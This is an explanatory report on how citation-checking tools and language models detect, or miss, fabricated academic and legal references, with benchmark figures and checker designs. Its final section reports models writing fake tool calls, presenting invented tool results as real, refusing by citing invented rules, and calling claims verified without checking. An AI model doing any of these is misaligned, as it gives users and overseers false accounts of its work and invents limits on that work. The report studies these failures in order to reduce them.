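Companies can change the service behind a model's name. Kim and colleagues ran the two Claude models on the development set in May 2026 and again in September, with the same instructions and settings. Sonnet's detection rate rose from 78.1% to 91.6%, and its false-positive rate from 12.7% to 16.1%. Opus's detection rate rose from 75.2% to 90.6%, and its false-positive rate from 7.2% to 15.4%. If 2% of entries were bad, Opus's precision would have dropped from about 18% to 11% despite its higher detection rate.

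Rephrasing the instructions also changed a model's false-positive rate by 10 to 37 percentage points, though it hardly changed the models' ranking. A published false-positive rate is therefore a poor guide to the rate a user will get with a different prompt a few months later.

Kim and colleagues also tested three newer models on 100 entries, 70 bad and 30 correct. With enough room to reason, GPT-5.5 caught 64% of the bad entries and flagged none of the correct ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 66% and DeepSeek-V4-Pro 70%, and each wrongly flagged one correct entry in its best run. This looks like an improvement on GPT-5.1, but 30 correct entries are too few to tell. A model that wrongly flags 9% of correct entries would have about a 6% chance of flagging none of the 30. All three models failed to flag most of the near-miss titles, and GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro also failed to flag most of the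 entirely invented papers, though there were only five entries of each type.

### False alarms in other tests

*CiteAudit* tests models on two collections. One has 3,586 real references from official bibliography records and 2,500 that the researchers falsified. The other has 2,889 real references and 467 bad ones from actual manuscripts and scholarly sites. The table gives detection rates and false-positive rates calculated from the paper's counts. GPTZero is a commercial checker.

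| | Falsified set: detection | Falsified set: false positives | Real-world set: detection | Real-world set: false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 91.4% | 0.0% | 78.4% | 47.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 99.0% | 93.8% | 74.7% | 26.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 75.2% | 14.2% | 75.2% | 14.3% |
| GPTZero | 72.4% | 17.4% | 72.4% | 47.0% |
| *CiteAudit*'s own system | 97.1% | 3.8% | 95.1% | 5.2% |

GPT-5.2 flagged none of the real references in one set and 1,379 of 2,889 in the other. *CiteAudit* still calls the results on the two sets strongly consistent, partly because GPTZero caught nearly the same share of bad references in both. That comparison ignores GPTZero's false-positive rate on real references, which rose from 17% to 47%. Messier formatting in manuscripts could explain some of the increase, but Sonnet 4.5's rate fell sharply.

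It isn't clear how much these models relied on memory. When the researchers told chat versions of commercial models to search, the models did not reliably do so, and the researchers could not see where the evidence came from.

Their own system checks a store of references it has already verified, then the web, then scholarly sources such as Google Scholar, and flags a reference only if none of them confirms it. With its real-world rates and a 2% base rate of invented references, about 27% of its flags would be right. This is close to the two-stage system's 26% on its second set. In both cases, the people who built the system also built the test.

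Independent tests of existing tools have been less encouraging. Badalova and Mayr, at the German social-science institute GESIS, ran five free checkers on 104 references from three documents. They had checked every reference by hand and found problems with 33, including wrong authors, venues and DOIs, and works they could not verify.

| Tool | Problem references caught (of 33) | Sound references flagged (of 71) |
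|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 |

HalRef flagged a slightly larger share of the sound references than of the faulty ones. For the other four tools, the detection rate was about twice the false-positive rate, as it was for GPT-5.1. If 2% of references were faulty, only about 4% of their flags would be right. The sample is small, and 26 of the 33 problem references came from one document, so the ranking of the tools could easily change. Badalova and Mayr attribute the errors to gaps in the databases, incomplete records and software that misread references when extracting them from PDFs, which can garble a title before the tool searches for it.

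### A detection rate without a false-positive rate

Neralla, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Detector*, tested the reference checker on AtomGPT, a public website with AI tools for science. They gave it 100 confirmed fabrications from papers accepted at the NeurIPS conference in 2025. The checker uses a small language model to split a reference into fields, searches Semantic Scholar, and scores how well each candidate matches, from 0 to 100:

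score = 0.60 × title match + 0.25 × author match + 0.15 × journal match

A reference counts as "verified" if its best score is 80 or more, "partial" if it is 60 to 79, and "likely hallucinated" if it is lower. Of the 100 fabricated references, 66 came out as likely hallucinated, 28 as partial and 6 as verified. Those six apparently passed because each resembled a real paper in the index. The detection rate is 94% if "partial" counts as a flag and 66% if it doesn't.

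Neralla and colleagues tested no real references, so their checker's false-positive rate is unknown. It may be a problem, because if Semantic Scholar is overloaded and returns no results, the checker finds no candidates and gives the reference a score of zero. That score would count as a correct detection in this test, but it would be a false alarm for a real reference.

The weights also determine which errors the checker can catch. A reference with the right title and journal but entirely wrong authors scores 75, so the checker labels it partial. A reference with the right authors and journal and a 90% title match scores 94, so the checker labels it verified even though the title is slightly wrong.

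Neralla and colleagues conclude that mismatched authors are the strongest sign of a fabricated reference, but their averages only partly support this. Author scores averaged just 3.5 for "likely hallucinated" references and 8.1 for "partial" ones, while title scores averaged 45.9 and 93.6, so the difference between those two verdicts was mostly in the title. Author scores mattered more in determining whether a reference with a convincing title was "verified", since the six that passed had an average author score of 60.4.

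### What counts as a fabricated reference

How well a checker does depends on which errors its users want it to find. *CiteAudit*'s broad definition requires every main field to match, but allows for differences in name formats and for preprints that later appeared elsewhere. HALLMARK is stricter in places. Some of its near-miss titles differ from the real one only by a hyphen, as in "self supervised" for "self-supervised", or by a British spelling in place of an American one, and few readers would call these differences inventions.

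There is a case for a broad definition, because a wrong list of authors credits the wrong people and language models often make such errors. But people make them too, so a wrong venue or a missing co-author doesn't show that a model wrote the reference or that nobody read the paper. Kim and colleagues point out that even careful authors differ over accents, how to write Asian names in the Latin alphabet, and author lists that change between versions of a paper.

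If flags on four types of real but misdescribed works count as false accusations, the ranking can reverse. The matching program alone then beats the two-stage system, because more of the two-stage system's extra flags count as mistakes. The benchmark's mix of errors also differs from that in documented cases. Of 72 documented cases that Kim and colleagues sorted by type, 40 were entirely invented papers, compared with only about one in eight of the bad entries in the development set. A checker that spots invented papers well but altered details poorly may therefore do better in practice than on the benchmark.

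Definitions and methods also affect the base rate. Badalova and Mayr describe an audit in *The Lancet* that found 4,046 fabricated references among about 97 million in PubMed Central, or 0.004%. The study behind the 0.27% estimate covered the same archive over different years, but the methods differ much more than the years do. The *Lancet* audit checked only references with a DOI or PubMed number, and counted one as fabricated only if the number led to a record that didn't match the reference and the researchers could not find the title. The other study estimated how much the share of unmatched titles had risen since before language models came into use.

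Conferences have started to penalise authors for hallucinated references without an agreed definition of one. ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, ran an automated reference checker on its 2026 submissions. According to Kim and colleagues, it rejected papers with confirmed hallucinations without full review, and reported a significant false-positive rate. ACL, the main conference on language processing, found citations to non-existent works in more than 100 papers it had already accepted for 2026. Kim and colleagues recommend that a flag prompt a person to look up the reference, rather than count as a finding against the paper's authors. They have also published the error type of each public entry in their benchmark, so that a conference can re-score the checkers under its own definition.

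## Why can a check that uses search still confirm a fabrication?

In March 2026, the Oregon Court of Appeals fined a lawyer $10,000 in *Doiban v. Oregon Liquor and Cannabis Commission* for a brief citing at least 15 nonexistent cases. The Volokh Conspiracy's *$10K Fine for Lawyer Who Filed Brief Apparently Containing Many Hallucinations* reprints much of the opinion, including the lawyer's explanation. He said his staff had found little on Westlaw and Lexis, so they turned to ordinary search engines, which led them to a page that looked like an analysis of Oregon law. They copied its citations and some of its wording into the brief, and nobody looked the cases up on Westlaw or Lexis before filing it.

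The lawyer, William Ghiorso, also told the court that Google's AI search will confirm many of the fabricated cases if someone asks whether they are real. The court repeated this claim but did not test it. It accepted his account only for the purpose of setting the fine, saying it did "not necessarily accept all of the representations as fact". According to Law & Crime, the presiding judge told him at the hearing, "It couldn't just be a search engine".

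Gizmodo reported that Ghiorso's staff had asked Google about the cases and got this answer. The quoted opinion only describes what Google's AI does "if one asks", which Ghiorso could have discovered after the court questioned him. The commission's lawyers searched for the cases by name, citation and quoted text, and reported in April 2025 that they could not find them. *Doiban* is therefore weak evidence that a search-based check misled anyone, but such checks can fail in several ways.

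### A wrong summary above the right results

Ghiorso's claim about Google is plausible. In late 2025, the consultant Chad Ratashak ran a small test, described in *Doppelgänger Hallucinations Test for Google Against the 22 Fake Citations*. He searched Google for 22 invented cases that a Missouri court had listed in a 2024 opinion, entering each title in quotation marks without a question. Google's ordinary results linked to the Missouri opinion every time, usually at the top, so anyone who opened the link could have learned that the case was fake.

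Google's AI still described 12 of the 22 fake cases as real. Ten searches returned an AI Overview, a summary written by Google's model, and five of those overviews made this mistake. For the other 12 titles, Ratashak switched to AI Mode, which answers at greater length, and seven of those answers made it too. One overview gave a detailed account of *Weber v. City of Cape Girardeau*, supposedly a defamation dispute. It included the information that later cases sometimes cite *Weber* as an example of a fictitious citation, but still described the case as real.

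In these searches, Google found the right page, but the model made an error when it wrote its summary. Some summaries included details from real cases with similar names, while others had no basis in the sources they cited. Ratashak ran one search per title and tried no real cases, so the test does not show how much more often Google's AI confirms real cases than fake ones. He suspects the AI would do worse on newly invented cases, because no court would have exposed them yet.

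A model that searches more thoroughly can do much better. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, in *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, planted errors in excerpts from legal briefs, mostly filed between 2012 and 2021. GPT-5, which could search legal databases and the web repeatedly, caught every non-existent citation and 97.1% of those whose volume and page number belonged to a different case. It caught only 18.2% of wrong page references within an opinion, because free databases often leave out the official page numbers. Liu and colleagues give no false-positive rate for these results. Because the errors were planted, there were probably few copies of the fake citations on the web for GPT-5 to find.

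### Invented references that are already in the index

Authors have published many invented references, and search engines index what authors publish. Badalova and Mayr took their base rates from Zhao, Wang and colleagues' *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026), which covers 2.5 million papers. Zhao and colleagues looked for titles that matched no known work:

1. Software searched for each title in a combined index built from Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, and matched 95.1% of the references.
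2. GPT-4o-mini removed entries that were probably not academic references, which left 2.33% unmatched.
3. The researchers refined how they extracted the remaining titles and searched again, which left 1.54%.
4. They searched Google Scholar for the rest, and accepted a title if Scholar returned a clear match or consistent evidence that several papers had cited it.

Some real references also fail to match. The unmatched share was fairly stable until late 2022, so Zhao and colleagues treated that level as ordinary error and counted only the excess. This method estimates how many references in a whole collection are invented, but does not identify which ones.

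| Collection | References checked | Estimated invented references, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 44.1 million | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | 21.2 million | 478 |
| SSRN | 26.8 million | 767 |
| PubMed Central (10% sample) | 19.2 million | 8,140 |

The last figure appears to be scaled up from the sample to the whole archive. If the trends continued to the end of the year, the four collections gained 146,932 invented references in 2025. An excess of unmatched titles could have other causes, but on arXiv it was larger in fields and papers whose writing showed more signs of language-model use.

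Most of the affected papers contain a few invented references among many real ones, which makes them easy to miss. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of the non-existent references in arXiv submissions get past its moderators. They also followed 2,241 bioRxiv preprints to publication and found that 85.3% of the invented references remained in the journal versions.

Google Scholar lists some works only because other papers cite them. Zhao and colleagues found that entries like this for works that don't exist have increased steeply since 2024. Their fourth step may accept such an entry if several papers cite it, so their estimate may leave out the most widely copied invented references. The rule is a sensible way to recognise obscure real works, but it becomes less reliable as more authors copy invented ones.

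A check that only looks for a Google Scholar entry can confirm a paper that doesn't exist. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, found an example while auditing 17,842 papers from three language-processing conferences, ACL, NAACL and EMNLP. Google Scholar lists a paper called "Distraction-based attack prompts", supposedly published at ACL in 2024. The proceedings contain no such paper, and the researchers could find nothing similar by the listed authors, yet at least two other papers cite it.

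For the audit, software picked out references that named an ACL conference or arXiv but had no close title match in four databases. Sakai and colleagues then checked the 2,950 papers containing these references by hand and found at least one invented reference in 295 of them, 20 from 2024 and 275 from 2025. The software had flagged most of the other 2,655 because of faulty text extraction or imperfect matching. The researchers also counted a reference as invented if a similar paper existed but at least two details, such as the authors and venue, matched no reliable source.

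They argue that citing an invented reference does not prove that a writer used a language model, because the writer may have copied it from a database in good faith. They recommend taking records from the original publisher or archive instead.

Legal databases had a similar problem with Varghese, the case ChatGPT invented in *Mata v. Avianca*. Judge Castel attached a copy of the fake decision to his sanctions order. According to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), Westlaw and Lexis initially included its full text and added links from its citations to other fake cases. For a few days, both services therefore contained the text of a case that ChatGPT had falsely said was available there. The companies then replaced the text with an image and now put a warning on opinions that discuss invented cases.

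Even when many pages repeat an invented reference, opening the cited source can expose it. *CITEANCHOR* (Tong, Nie and Zhang, 2026) gives the example of "A survey on efficient deployment of large language models", a supposed 2023 preprint. Three checks using GPT-5.6 Luna, two of them with search, accepted it as real. One cited a web page that repeated the title and authors. But the preprint number in the reference leads to a different paper, and no bibliographic record has the title.

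### A real record that does not match

A search may also find a real work that resembles the reference, and the model may accept it as a match despite the differences. Ordinary software also makes this mistake. UNC Law Library reports that Westlaw and Lexis have occasionally linked an invented case to a real case with the same volume and page number.

In another of Tong and colleagues' examples, a reference has the title of a real paper, ATOM3D, but lists ten authors, seven of whom are not among the paper's 13. The same three checks accepted it. *CiteAudit*'s system attributed the mismatched authors to shortened or inconsistent records, and the other two wrongly reported that the authors matched.

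Tong and colleagues designed CiteAnchor to handle both kinds of error. It first follows any identifier in the reference and searches databases suited to the type of source, such as papers or books. It searches the wider web only if these give no plausible match. Software then compares each field of the reference with the record, distinguishing details the record contradicts from those it lacks. A language model judges only the comparisons the software cannot settle.

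If CiteAnchor flags a reference, it then checks separately whether the evidence points to exactly one real work. It finds one for ATOM3D and returns the correct record, so a reviewer can compare the two author lists. The survey on deployment has no single match, so CiteAnchor flags the reference without suggesting a replacement.

Tong and colleagues tested the system on *CiteAudit*'s real-world references, which other researchers had chosen and labelled. The rates below are calculated from Tong and colleagues' counts. Each check used GPT-5.6 Luna. The last column assumes that 2% of references are bad.

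| Check | Detection rate | False-positive rate | Precision at a 2% base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model without search | 25.7% | 1.9% | 22% |
| *CiteAudit*'s system | 77.3% | 4.2% | 28% |
| CiteAnchor | 80.9% | 1.9% | 47% |

Much of the improvement seems to come from comparing the records carefully. When the model judged the same retrieved records in a single step, the F1 score, which combines precision and detection rate, fell from 0.841 to 0.643.

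A second test used 423 bad references, of which 252 could be traced to a real work and 171 could not. Going by the researchers' percentages, GPT-5.6 Luna with ordinary web search flagged the reference and found the right work in about 194 of the 252 traceable cases, compared with 158 for CiteAnchor. But Luna with web search correctly concluded that the reference was bad and had no identifiable source in only 53 of the 171 untraceable cases, compared with 158 for CiteAnchor. In the rest, it either accepted the reference or suggested a real work without enough evidence.

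These tests score the system's answers. They do not measure whether people make fewer mistakes when they can see the source record.

### Changes that the model makes while copying

A model may find the right record but still change details when writing it out. If the check then compares the reference with the model's copy, it is no longer using the database's record.

Szeider's answer, which he calls unmediated export, is to keep the record away from the model. In his system, the model searches DBLP, the computer-science index, and passes on the identifier of the paper it chooses. Software then fetches the entry from DBLP, changes only the short label that the author's document uses to cite it, and writes it to a file. The model receives the file's location but not the entry.

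He tested three setups with Claude Sonnet 4.5, using 104 deliberately vague requests such as "Grassi's paper on computer virus from 2025". The table shows averages over three runs.

| | Web search | DBLP, model writes the entry | DBLP, software writes the entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entirely correct | 28.2% | 47.1% | 82.7% |
| Details missing | 16.4% | 36.5% | 0.0% |
| Wrong details | 6.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
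| Wrong paper | 18.6% | 15.1% | 15.7% |
| Nothing found | 30.1% | 1.3% | 1.6% |

With web search, the model changed an unfamiliar name, "Ma'mon Abu Hammad", to "Manal Abu Hammad", and invented page numbers when it could not find the real ones. The two DBLP columns measure copying better, because inventing a missing page number is not a copying error. In those columns, the model often left out the DOI, volume or page numbers, but it got no details wrong. The test therefore supports exporting records directly, without passing them through the model, mainly as a way to keep them complete.

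The design of the test also guaranteed the software's perfect score on details. Szeider took the correct answers from DBLP, so an entry fetched from DBLP had to match once the model had picked the right paper. The model picked the wrong paper about as often in all three arrangements, largely because the requests were ambiguous. Unmediated export would then deliver a complete and accurate record of the wrong paper. Szeider suggests showing the user the candidates and asking which one they meant.

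### Searches that never ran

A model may also report the result of a search it did not perform. The chat models that skipped searches in *CiteAudit*'s tests did not necessarily claim to have run them, but tests with other tools show how false claims of this kind can arise.

To search, a model writes a request, and the software around it runs the search and adds the results to the model's context. If the model keeps writing after the request, it may supply an answer before any results arrive. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) found this pattern when examining wrong answers from 13 models. Among the commercial models, 469 wrong answers came from runs in which no tool ran, and in 462 of these the model had written a tool request and a final answer together. The software gave priority to the final answer and ended the run without carrying out the request.

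The share of wrong answers involving fabricated tool use ranged from zero for GPT-4o to 42.5% for Hermes 3, a small open model. These rates depend heavily on the software. Qwen2.5-14B called tools in 61% of runs with this setup, but in 93.5% when it used its built-in format for tool calls.

Removing the tools can have a similar effect. *AgentAM* (2026) describes an assistant for metal 3D printing whose instructions required it to use tools for every numerical answer. With the tools removed, the language model wrote fake tool calls in 80.4% of runs, and in 17.5% it also invented the results and presented them as real. Under a neutral prompt, it wrote no fake calls, but it answered 90% of requests for a model's output with predictions or recommendations, and never mentioned that no such model was available.

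In other cases the search runs but fails. Sethi and Kenzhebayev (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, tested 1,024 requests for which the tool always returned something unusable. In 14.1% of responses, the model stated a value the tool had not supplied or refused by citing an invented rule or limitation. With the standard instructions of CrewAI, a framework for building agents, the figure was 24.7%. So a failed lookup can lead to a false confirmation as well as the false alarms caused by incomplete databases.

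Sethi and Kenzhebayev cut the rate of these errors from 14.1% to 0.87% by instructing the model to output whether retrieval was "OK" or "FAILED" before answering. They suggest that the original instructions gave the model no explicit way to report a failure. However, the model generates this status line itself, so the line could also be wrong.

It is safer for software, rather than the model, to decide when a check is needed and to run it. *Why Didn't It Check?* (2026) tested two models that were told not to guess and could settle a question with one tool call. One sometimes answered without making the call. In 64 cases where evidence was needed, an automatic rule added 21 missing calls. This corrected all 10 wrong answers that had lacked evidence and kept the 11 that had been right by luck. The other model, Gemma 4, called the tool in all 512 of its first responses. These tasks were artificial,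 and none of the tests of missing or failed tool calls asked models to check references, so the rates may differ for reference checks.

A model may also run a search that is too shallow to justify its claim. *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (2025), a framework for assessing AI agents, uses the term "Fabricated Verification" for cases where an agent calls something "confirmed" without opening an authoritative source or getting explicit confirmation from a tool. By this standard, an agent that has seen only search snippets may report what they contain but should not call the information verified.
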